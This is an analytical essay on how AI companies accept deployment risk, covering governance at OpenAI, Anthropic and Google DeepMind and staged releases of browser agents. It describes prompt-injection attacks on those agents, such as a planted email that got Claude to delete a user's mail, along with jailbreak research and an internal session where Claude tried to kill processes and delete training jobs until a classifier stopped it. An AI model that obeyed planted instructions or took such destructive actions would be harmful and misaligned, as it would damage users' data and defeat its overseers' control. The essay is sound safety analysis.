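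The framework would not have settled who signed for prompt injection in OpenAI's Atlas browser. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A hijacked agent that forwards an email or empties one bank account falls far short of that. OpenAI's other safety work covers lesser harms, but the framework doesn't name anyone who accepts them. It also doesn't set a date when an acceptance expires. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* partly makes up for the missing date with its written record of conditions under which the justification might fail.

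### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ties the main decision to a Risk Report, published every three to six months, rather than to each release. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed in early December (Anthropic, 2026). A Risk Report covers every model the public can use and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

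Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then approve it and decide on any deployment that follows from it. Afterwards they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that can elect board members.

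The board and the Trust must both approve the report if marginal risk plays a major part in the case, that is, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. The military rule also requires a senior signature in some cases, but it depends on the size of the risk rather than the kind of argument. Company leaders under commercial pressure will find the marginal risk argument tempting, so the extra check is sensible. But if the chief executive and the officer judged a risk high and justified it by the benefits alone, the procedure would not require the board's approval.

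If, between Risk Reports, Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after recognising them to publish, so staff may be using the model before the analysis appears. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5 in August 2026 and said it was already using the stronger one heavily. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must consider whether its decisions to deploy such models still seem reasonable.

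Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, left less to the signers' judgement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The rewritten policy of February 2026 relies more on judgement, though Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Because this pause rests on the signers' judgement, they can also decide to end it.

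### Google DeepMind's route, and who can overrule whom

Google DeepMind assigns the decision to committees. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a critical capability level goes on general release only after the appropriate corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. The previous version named three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Neither version names an individual who accepts the risk.

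| Company | Who makes the case | Who accepts the risk | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff write the reports and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designated person | The board |
| Anthropic, in most cases | Internal experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody under the Risk Report procedure, though the board and the Trust learn of the decision |
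| Anthropic, if marginal risk is central | Internal experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board or the Trust, by withholding approval |
| Google DeepMind | Staff prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified |

Boards have more power than the last column shows, because any company's board can replace its chief executive, but that is a drastic way to stop one release. At two of the three companies, the chief executive can overrule the safety specialists. Anthropic may be an exception, because its procedure has no rule for a disagreement between its two signers.

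### The document a signer reads

A chief executive cannot repeat thousands of tests, so the decision to deploy depends on someone else's account of them. In aviation and nuclear power, that account is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence a reader can check.

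Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report bases its conclusion on a series of claims about misaligned models. One is that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Another claim is that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. A signer who doubts that claim has reason to doubt the whole conclusion.

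The structure also lets a reader check whether the supporting evidence is independent. Two checks that can fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, provide little more evidence than one. A bare list of four supporting claims looks equally strong whether or not they share such a weakness.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results favourably. She thinks engineers producing a safety case should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

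In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without reading the contractor's reports.

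In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues favour safety cases for advanced AI but criticise AI researchers for adopting the idea without enough of the method that established industries built around it. They rework a safety case about a deceptive model that could help people make weapons. On this view, an argument that merely confirms what its writer hoped is a badly made safety case that needs more rigour.

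That answers only part of Leveson's objection, because a rigorous writer can still be biased. A better answer is that critics can challenge a written argument. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the independent evaluator METR, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR could identify the gap because Anthropic had set out its reasoning. The invented firm could get a similar benefit by paying a second team to write the case against release and requiring the vice-president to read both cases.

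### How independent the checks are

The invented firm follows Campos and colleagues' framework for AI risk management, which separates three jobs. A risk owner manages the risk, a board-level body oversees the decision, and auditors who do not report to the risk owner check that the process works. The separation matters because the risk owner usually wants the product to succeed.

At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve for a year and need the chief executive's approval to stay on, even if they have repeatedly recommended delaying the chief executive's plans. The group may seek opinions from outside experts, and OpenAI promises outside testing of models and safeguards when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Those testers supply evidence for the decision, whereas an auditor would check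 whether the company had followed its own procedure. The framework provides for an auditor only in computer security.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer combines several of the jobs that Campos and colleagues keep apart. The officer approves deployments, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic limits this conflict of interest by letting staff report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report and can object to it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

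External reviewers do examine the substance. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve their selection. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at other times. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

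Two recent statements by Anthropic have made the trigger harder to apply. On 9 November, the company said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research. But the policy requires the review when a model crosses the threshold, so the announcement to investors may not trigger one.

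The reviewers also comment too late to affect the decision under review, though their doubts can improve the next one. They receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive and the officer have already signed. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November 2026. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. By then, nearly four months had passed and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

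METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is a reasonable compromise because readers know when they are not seeing the full argument. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude might catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent reviewer, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment.

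One way to bring outsiders in sooner is to put them inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and proposes their use as one of five principles for legislation. These evaluators could raise doubts before anyone signs for the risk. They would still need protection, because a company that disliked their findings could end their access.

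### The dismissals at OpenAI

Signers also depend on employees willing to bring them bad news. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

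The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from the investigation. A company needs to protect confidential information, and employees can break the rules while doing useful safety work. But even a justified dismissal can make colleagues more cautious about talking to an evaluator if they do not know what they are allowed to say. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about a violation and request a summary of test results. A company could go further by writing down what staff may tell an outside evaluator and having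 the board's safety committee review any dismissal that involves such contact. The chief executive who accepts the risk would then not make the final decision about dismissing people who may have been warning about it.

### Decisions made or checked outside the company

Governments can also override an organization's sign-off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. It notes that OpenAI at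 first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The episode showed that an outside body can stop a deployment after a company has accepted the risk. Such a body would be a better check if companies and the public knew its rules. NIST's authorizing official has to state the terms of a decision in writing, so a system's owner knows what to fix. A developer that doesn't know what level of risk would trigger a withdrawal can't design its safeguards to stay below it.

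The White House has taken a softer approach to how companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers in the accord: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. These layers are close to the division of roles that Campos and colleagues recommend.

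The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The companies must therefore hire auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply. The accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that it carries no penalty for missing a deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

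That criticism is fair about enforcement, but the auditors could still make a difference if they can publish their findings or take them directly to the board. If they report only to the executive who hired them, they will have little more independence than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

### What should reopen an acceptance

An acceptance applies to one system under specific conditions, and AI products change constantly. OpenAI's framework requires a new review of any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. This includes an existing model that gains significant new features, or a minor update that turns out to be much more capable than expected. The invented firm should also reconsider its acceptance before it connects the agent to users' bank accounts, even if the model stays the same, because each successful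 attack could then cost far more than $500.

New evidence can undermine a decision to accept a risk even if the product hasn't changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months, during which its assessment relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. An acceptance that required regular proof that each safeguard was running could have lapsed much sooner.

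Wider use is easier to anticipate. The vice-president at the invented firm accepted the risk for up to five million users, so someone has to track the number of users and tell the vice-president as it approaches that limit. A change in who uses the agent can matter as much as growth. If companies start giving it to their finance departments, the average loss from an attack will rise even if the number of users does not.

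After an incident, the firm has to ask whether its estimate was wrong. MIL-STD-882E requires a new formal acceptance whenever a known hazard turns out to pose a higher risk than people had thought, and someone more senior may have to sign it. If the firm estimated 4,000 thefts a year at an average of $500 each, one theft does not refute the estimate, but a single theft of $1 million might, because the firm may have overlooked a type of victim.

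The firm should let the engineer on duty switch the agent off without the vice-president's permission, but require a new signature to switch it back on. A mistaken shutdown costs the firm some sales, but having to find the vice-president while an attack is spreading may leave thousands of users exposed for hours.

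## Pilot groups and staged release

The vice-president at the invented firm has accepted the agent's risk for up to five million users, but the firm doesn't have to start with that many. It can begin with a pilot group, a limited set of users who get a capability before general release, and decide later whether to offer the agent to everyone else.

### What a pilot does

A pilot limits the damage if the firm's estimate is wrong. The firm expects hidden instructions to cost each user $2 a year. If the true figure is a hundred times higher, 1,000 pilot users would lose $200,000 in a year, which the firm could refund, whereas a million users would lose $200 million.

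Pilots also reveal failures that testers missed, because people use the agent on systems and tasks where testers didn't think to attack it, such as an old payroll system, a supplier's badly built portal or a calendar shared with forty other people. When something goes wrong, the firm can fix it and add the case to its tests before more people get the agent.

Stopping is also easier early on. A thousand people who know they are taking part in an experiment lose little if the firm switches the agent off. After a year of general release, customers have rearranged their work around the agent and the sales team has promised it to others, so managers have strong reasons to keep it running while they look for a fix.

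### Claude in Chrome with 1,000 users

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a browser extension, then called Claude for Chrome, that lets its Claude models read pages, click and fill in forms. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) reports that Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. The company kept the group small so it could develop better security practices.

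Anthropic had already tested the extension by attacking it. In one test, an email calling for "mailbox hygiene" contained instructions to delete the user's other emails and a claim that no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted them. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports the results for all 123 test cases, which covered 29 attack scenarios. Claude ran in an experimental "autonomous mode", acting without asking the user. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. In a separate test of browser-specific attacks, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to 0%.

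About one attack in nine (11.2%) therefore still worked in the main test. Most pilot users probably faced less risk than that, because Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode and the figure doesn't include the effect of users refusing requests. By default, users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked them before risky actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of website.

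Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* and thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about such risks. He nevertheless considered Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen. He is right that nobody should release an agent with that failure rate to millions of people, but a pilot of 1,000 volunteers with confirmations switched on is easier to defend, provided they understand what they are volunteering for. His doubt about users' decisions was harder to answer, and Anthropic's later research supported it.

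### The beta of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the extension from a research preview to a beta and opened it to everyone on the Max plan. It said better resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. Anthropic had built an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work, adapting as it went. The attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic then tested four models against this attacker with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with improved safeguards.

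| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from better safeguards around the model, including better classifiers for spotting hidden instructions in web content. Replacing Sonnet 4 with the newer Opus 4.5 while keeping the August safeguards lowers the rate from 10.7% to 7.6%, whereas improving the safeguards and keeping Sonnet 4 lowers it to 2.0%.

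The August safeguards also look weaker against the new attacker. They cut successful attacks by less than a quarter, compared with just over half in the original August test.

Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". Its figures are for single attempts, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times at a 1.4% success rate would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Subscribers could read Anthropic's warning and figures before they installed the extension, but the announcement did not say how low the rate had to be before the company would widen access.

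### General availability

Anthropic took the extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, out of beta in late August 2026, as GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported, and made it available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes how the defenses had changed. The company trains its models on a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Detectors called probes scan each page or email and warn Claude if the content looks like an attack. Before Claude acts, a classifier compares the action with what the user asked for and blocks it if they do not match.

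With this classifier in place, Anthropic stopped asking users to approve every action. Claude now takes actions that the classifier labels safe, unless the user turns off automatic approval. It still cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it still asks permission before visiting financial sites or taking certain risky steps, such as downloading a file.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that the risk "is not zero" and says users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. It strongly advises against using the extension to manage money, handle legal documents, process medical information or work in accounts that contain sensitive company data. But the launch announcement recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, which often hold sensitive company data. A customer could easily follow the announcement and unknowingly go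 against the safety advice.

### Replacing the user's approval

Anthropic's main evidence for automatic approval comes from its programming agent, Claude Code, where the same mechanism is called "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless.

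The company therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task, and at one point the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not actually run. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

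Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, and 110 would still have got through. Human approval added almost nothing for commands like these. Browser users might do better than the testers, because an unexpected purchase is easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code and because the testers were not risking their own files. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people do think about a request for approval when it concerns something larger than the next command.

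Most of Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of Apollo's findings to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, but these were 72 scenarios run ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks. An outside report in September 2026 disputed how well a related approval system works.

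Anthropic's employees were in effect an early pilot group for auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that members of the Claude Code team told him almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The company describes one internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress, but the classifier stopped it. A trial like this can find failures before customers encounter them, though Anthropic's staff know far more about the agent's weaknesses than most customers do.

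HSE's reasoning about safeguards would allow a firm to replace users' approval with something that protects them better, and Anthropic has a good case that it did so for routine programming commands. The case is weaker for browsing, because Anthropic notes that the data are specific to Claude Code, and Trajectory Labs did not test the safeguards built into the Chrome extension. Automatic approval also has the same weakness as the hybrid weld inspection, since no person checks what the classifier wrongly passes. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

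### What the 2026 figures reveal about the earlier release

By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original browser test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the probes and classifiers. The company retired the test, which made sense because a test that every model passes can't show which model or safeguard is better. The old test could still be useful as a routine check, since a sudden failure would reveal that a safeguard had stopped working.

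Anthropic's newer test uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Against Opus 4.5, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded without safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, only 3.8% succeeded. With both the probes and the new classifier, the rate was 0% for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

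In November 2025, Anthropic opened the beta to every Max subscriber when its measured rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 was 1.4%. Nine months later, better attackers got past the same model and the best safeguards of that time about twelve times as often. An estimate of expected harm based on the 1.4% would therefore have been about twelve times too low for users who faced attackers that skilled.

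The safeguards account for most of the gap. They had cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in November, but against the newer attacks they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. They had probably learned to detect the kinds of attack Anthropic already knew about, and gave little protection against others.

Releasing the beta may still have been reasonable. Few criminals may have had attacks this good in 2025, and Anthropic had told subscribers that meaningful risk remained. But the company could only test its product against the attackers it had, and the same limit applies to the 2026 figures of 0% to 0.3%. Those figures are more reassuring, partly because the attacks are harder and partly because the action classifier can block a harmful step even when the probes have missed the instruction behind it. Someone may still find attacks that get past both the probes and the classifier.

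### Why the rates do not form a trend

Anthropic has published success rates from several tests of its browser agent.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Claude in autonomous mode, with launch safeguards | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Professional testers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
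| Professional testers' attacks, August 2026 | Current models with probes and classifier | 0% to 0.3% |
| Known techniques combined, undated safety page | Opus 4.8 era, then-current configuration | Under 0.08% |

Opus 4.5 was the same model in both of its rows, but the attacks had changed, so the first three rows don't show that the agent became much safer and then more dangerous than ever. Only the third and fourth rows can be compared with each other, because they come from the same test. Together they are good evidence that the product improved.

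A company that reruns an old test may have to change the conditions. In the November 2025 test, the models answered without extended reasoning. That reasoning cannot be switched off in Fable 5, so Anthropic left it on for all the models in 2026. The model that had judged whether each attack succeeded was no longer available, so Anthropic used a better one and checked the successes by hand, which produced fewer false alarms. More accurate judging could therefore explain part of any fall in the attack success rate.

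The rates also exclude attacks that Claude never saw. Suppose testers plant 100 hidden instructions. One agent comes across 40 and obeys four (10%), while another comes across 80 and obeys six (7.5%). The second agent has the lower rate but does more harm. Anthropic notes that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the newer models, so the difference in actual harm may be somewhat smaller than the difference in rates.

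None of these tests covers every way of taking over the agent. In July 2026, during the beta, *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that security researchers had found a way for other browser extensions to trigger Claude's actions with a few lines of code. An agent could have a 0% attack success rate in tests of hidden instructions in web pages and still be open to this kind of attack.

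### How OpenAI released Atlas

OpenAI started with a much larger group. It launched Atlas publicly on 21 October 2025. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) reported that the company hoped to make ChatGPT people's starting point on the internet. The agent-mode preview was open to paying subscribers, so OpenAI mainly tried to limit what could go wrong in each session rather than how many people took part.

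Atlas also had a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, in which the agent was supposed to pause if the user moved to another tab. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) describes trying it on GitHub and a bank's website. Both times, the agent carried on after he switched to another application. Two sites are too few to show how often Watch Mode failed, but a small pilot could have found this fault before the public launch.

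Two days after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that people were already sharing successful attacks on social media. In one, a button on a web page secretly replaced the contents of the user's clipboard when the agent clicked it, so the user might later paste a malicious link.

Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said that the company had prioritized systems for quickly identifying and blocking attack campaigns. A large release helps here because OpenAI can look for signs of an attack across all its users and, once it recognises one, protect the rest. Willison liked the idea but pointed out that it does not protect the first victims.

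By December OpenAI had added the automated attacker that discovered the resignation-letter attack. The attacker sends a hidden instruction to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again, repeating this as needed. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage. OpenAI reported that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, and that it could steer the agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps. But these weaknesses had been open in a public product for up to two months, and a smaller first release would have exposed fewer people while OpenAI looked for them.

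Atlas kept changing after that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list new versions on 24 February, 3 March and 10 March 2026. The February version made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails. This made it more useful, but it might also read far more text from strangers in a single task. If it reads ten times as many emails and the share of malicious ones stays the same, it meets ten times as many attacks. This increase would not appear in the attack success rate or the number of users.

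OpenAI closed its Atlas browser for product reasons, not safety ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the decision to a wish to combine several products in one desktop app. The app includes a browser that can log into accounts and download files, and a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. The article also reports that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' credentials. By late 2026 the separate browser was gone, but the app that replaced it had the same hazard.

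OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days to save their bookmarks and move elsewhere. A firm stopping an attack could not wait that long, so it has good reason to make sure it can switch off the agent without closing the whole browser.

### What a pilot cannot show

A pilot may run without incident because the agent has too few users to be worth attacking. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction to the agent in a forum post that reaches 100,000 of the world's one billion web users (an invented round number). If 1,000 people use the agent, the post will reach an average of 0.1 of them. With a 10% success rate and $500 per theft, the criminal can expect to make $5. If ten million people use the same agent, the post will reach about 1,000 of them, and the criminal can expect to make $50,000.

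Rare harms are unlikely to appear in a small group even if attackers take an interest. A three-month pilot with 1,000 people gives the firm 250 user-years of experience. If none of them is harmed, the yearly chance of harm could still be as high as about 1.2% per user, by the 3/*n* rule. At ten million users, that would be 120,000 victims a year. To rule out a rate that is unacceptable at full scale, the firm would need a pilot so much longer or larger that it would hardly count as a limited trial.

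Volunteers also differ from later users. Someone who pays at least $100 a month for an AI subscription and signs up for an experimental browser agent probably knows more about its risks than the average customer, and may be quicker to stop it when it does something odd. But they may also connect more accounts and give the agent harder jobs. The firm can't tell from the pilot alone which difference matters more.

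If an agent forwards a confidential email to a stranger and then finishes its task, the user may never find out. A firm that relies on complaints will count that session as a success. The absence of reported incidents means little unless the firm records what the agent does and has someone check those records for attacks.

The product can also change between the pilot and the general release. Claude in Chrome's first users approved risky actions themselves, whereas most users after August 2026 rely on a classifier to approve them. A year of experience with user approval provides little evidence of how often classifier approval will fail, so Anthropic had to get that evidence from tests.

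### A rule for widening access

A firm needs to write its rule for widening access before the pilot begins, as it does with other acceptance criteria. "No serious incidents in three months" is a poor rule because a small pilot would probably pass it even if the agent were unsafe.

A better rule would require that new attacks, written by people who did not build the safeguards, rarely succeed. The firm should run the same attacks on the previous version of its agent, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agent improved or the test was easier. It should also leave a margin for attackers to improve. The attack success rate Anthropic measured for one model and its safeguards rose twelvefold in nine months. A single case is weak evidence, but a firm that wanted to keep the rate below 1% for the next year could reasonably require less than 0.1% today.

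The rule should specify how many tasks the agent must complete and how many pages or emails it must read during the pilot, since weeks of light use provide little evidence. If too few real attacks arrive, the firm can send harmless test attacks to pilot users who have agreed to receive them. A hidden instruction might, for example, tell the agent to email a test address that the firm controls. These tests would also show whether the firm's monitoring detects a successful attack.

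Organizations should add users and give the agent more freedom in separate steps. In August 2026 Anthropic ended the beta and introduced automatic approval in the same announcement. If losses had then risen, it would have been harder to tell whether the new approval system or the attention that a general release attracts had caused the increase. The invented firm could keep manual approval while it grows from 1,000 users to 50,000, then switch half of them to automatic approval and compare the two groups.

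Finally, the rule should name the events that would return the agent to an earlier stage, such as a theft that the monitoring missed or a test in which the rate rises above the limit. Otherwise, the firm will have to decide what justifies moving back during an incident, when it has the most to lose by admitting a problem.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

The danger with a browser agent comes mostly from outsiders who attack its users, but the users of a model that is very good at hacking may be attackers themselves. A developer that admits the first 1,000 volunteers could be admitting criminals. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it feared that wider access would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners,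 along with about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code.

This arrangement protected the public and gave defenders a head start, but it was a poor way to learn about misuse, since a bank's security team is unlikely to try to attack a power grid. Anthropic would have to find out another way whether its safeguards could stop people who wanted to carry out such an attack.

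Anthropic said in advance, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that lifting the restriction for general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber abilities. To the company's knowledge, no developer yet had such safeguards. This was a better rule than waiting for a period without incidents, but it set no measurable standard, so Anthropic had to judge for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

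On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. When the classifiers detected one, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic made the classifiers strict and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, went only to existing partners.

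Before the release, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. They found none, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale.

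Three days later, US export controls forced both models out of use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique prompted the order. When the models returned, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The earlier testing had evidently not settled whether the safeguards were strong enough for a general release. Anthropic did stage access to Fable 5 on its subscription plans, but it did so because computing capacity was limited. If it had first given the guarded version to a few thousand people and offered a reward for breaking the safeguards, someone might have reported the technique while far fewer people had access.

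Anthropic has never fully lifted the restriction on the unguarded version, but it has widened access in steps, adding about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. In August 2026, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the model was available in its own security product and would soon be in its partners' defense tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version remains limited to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, and security teams have to apply for its advanced cyber abilities.

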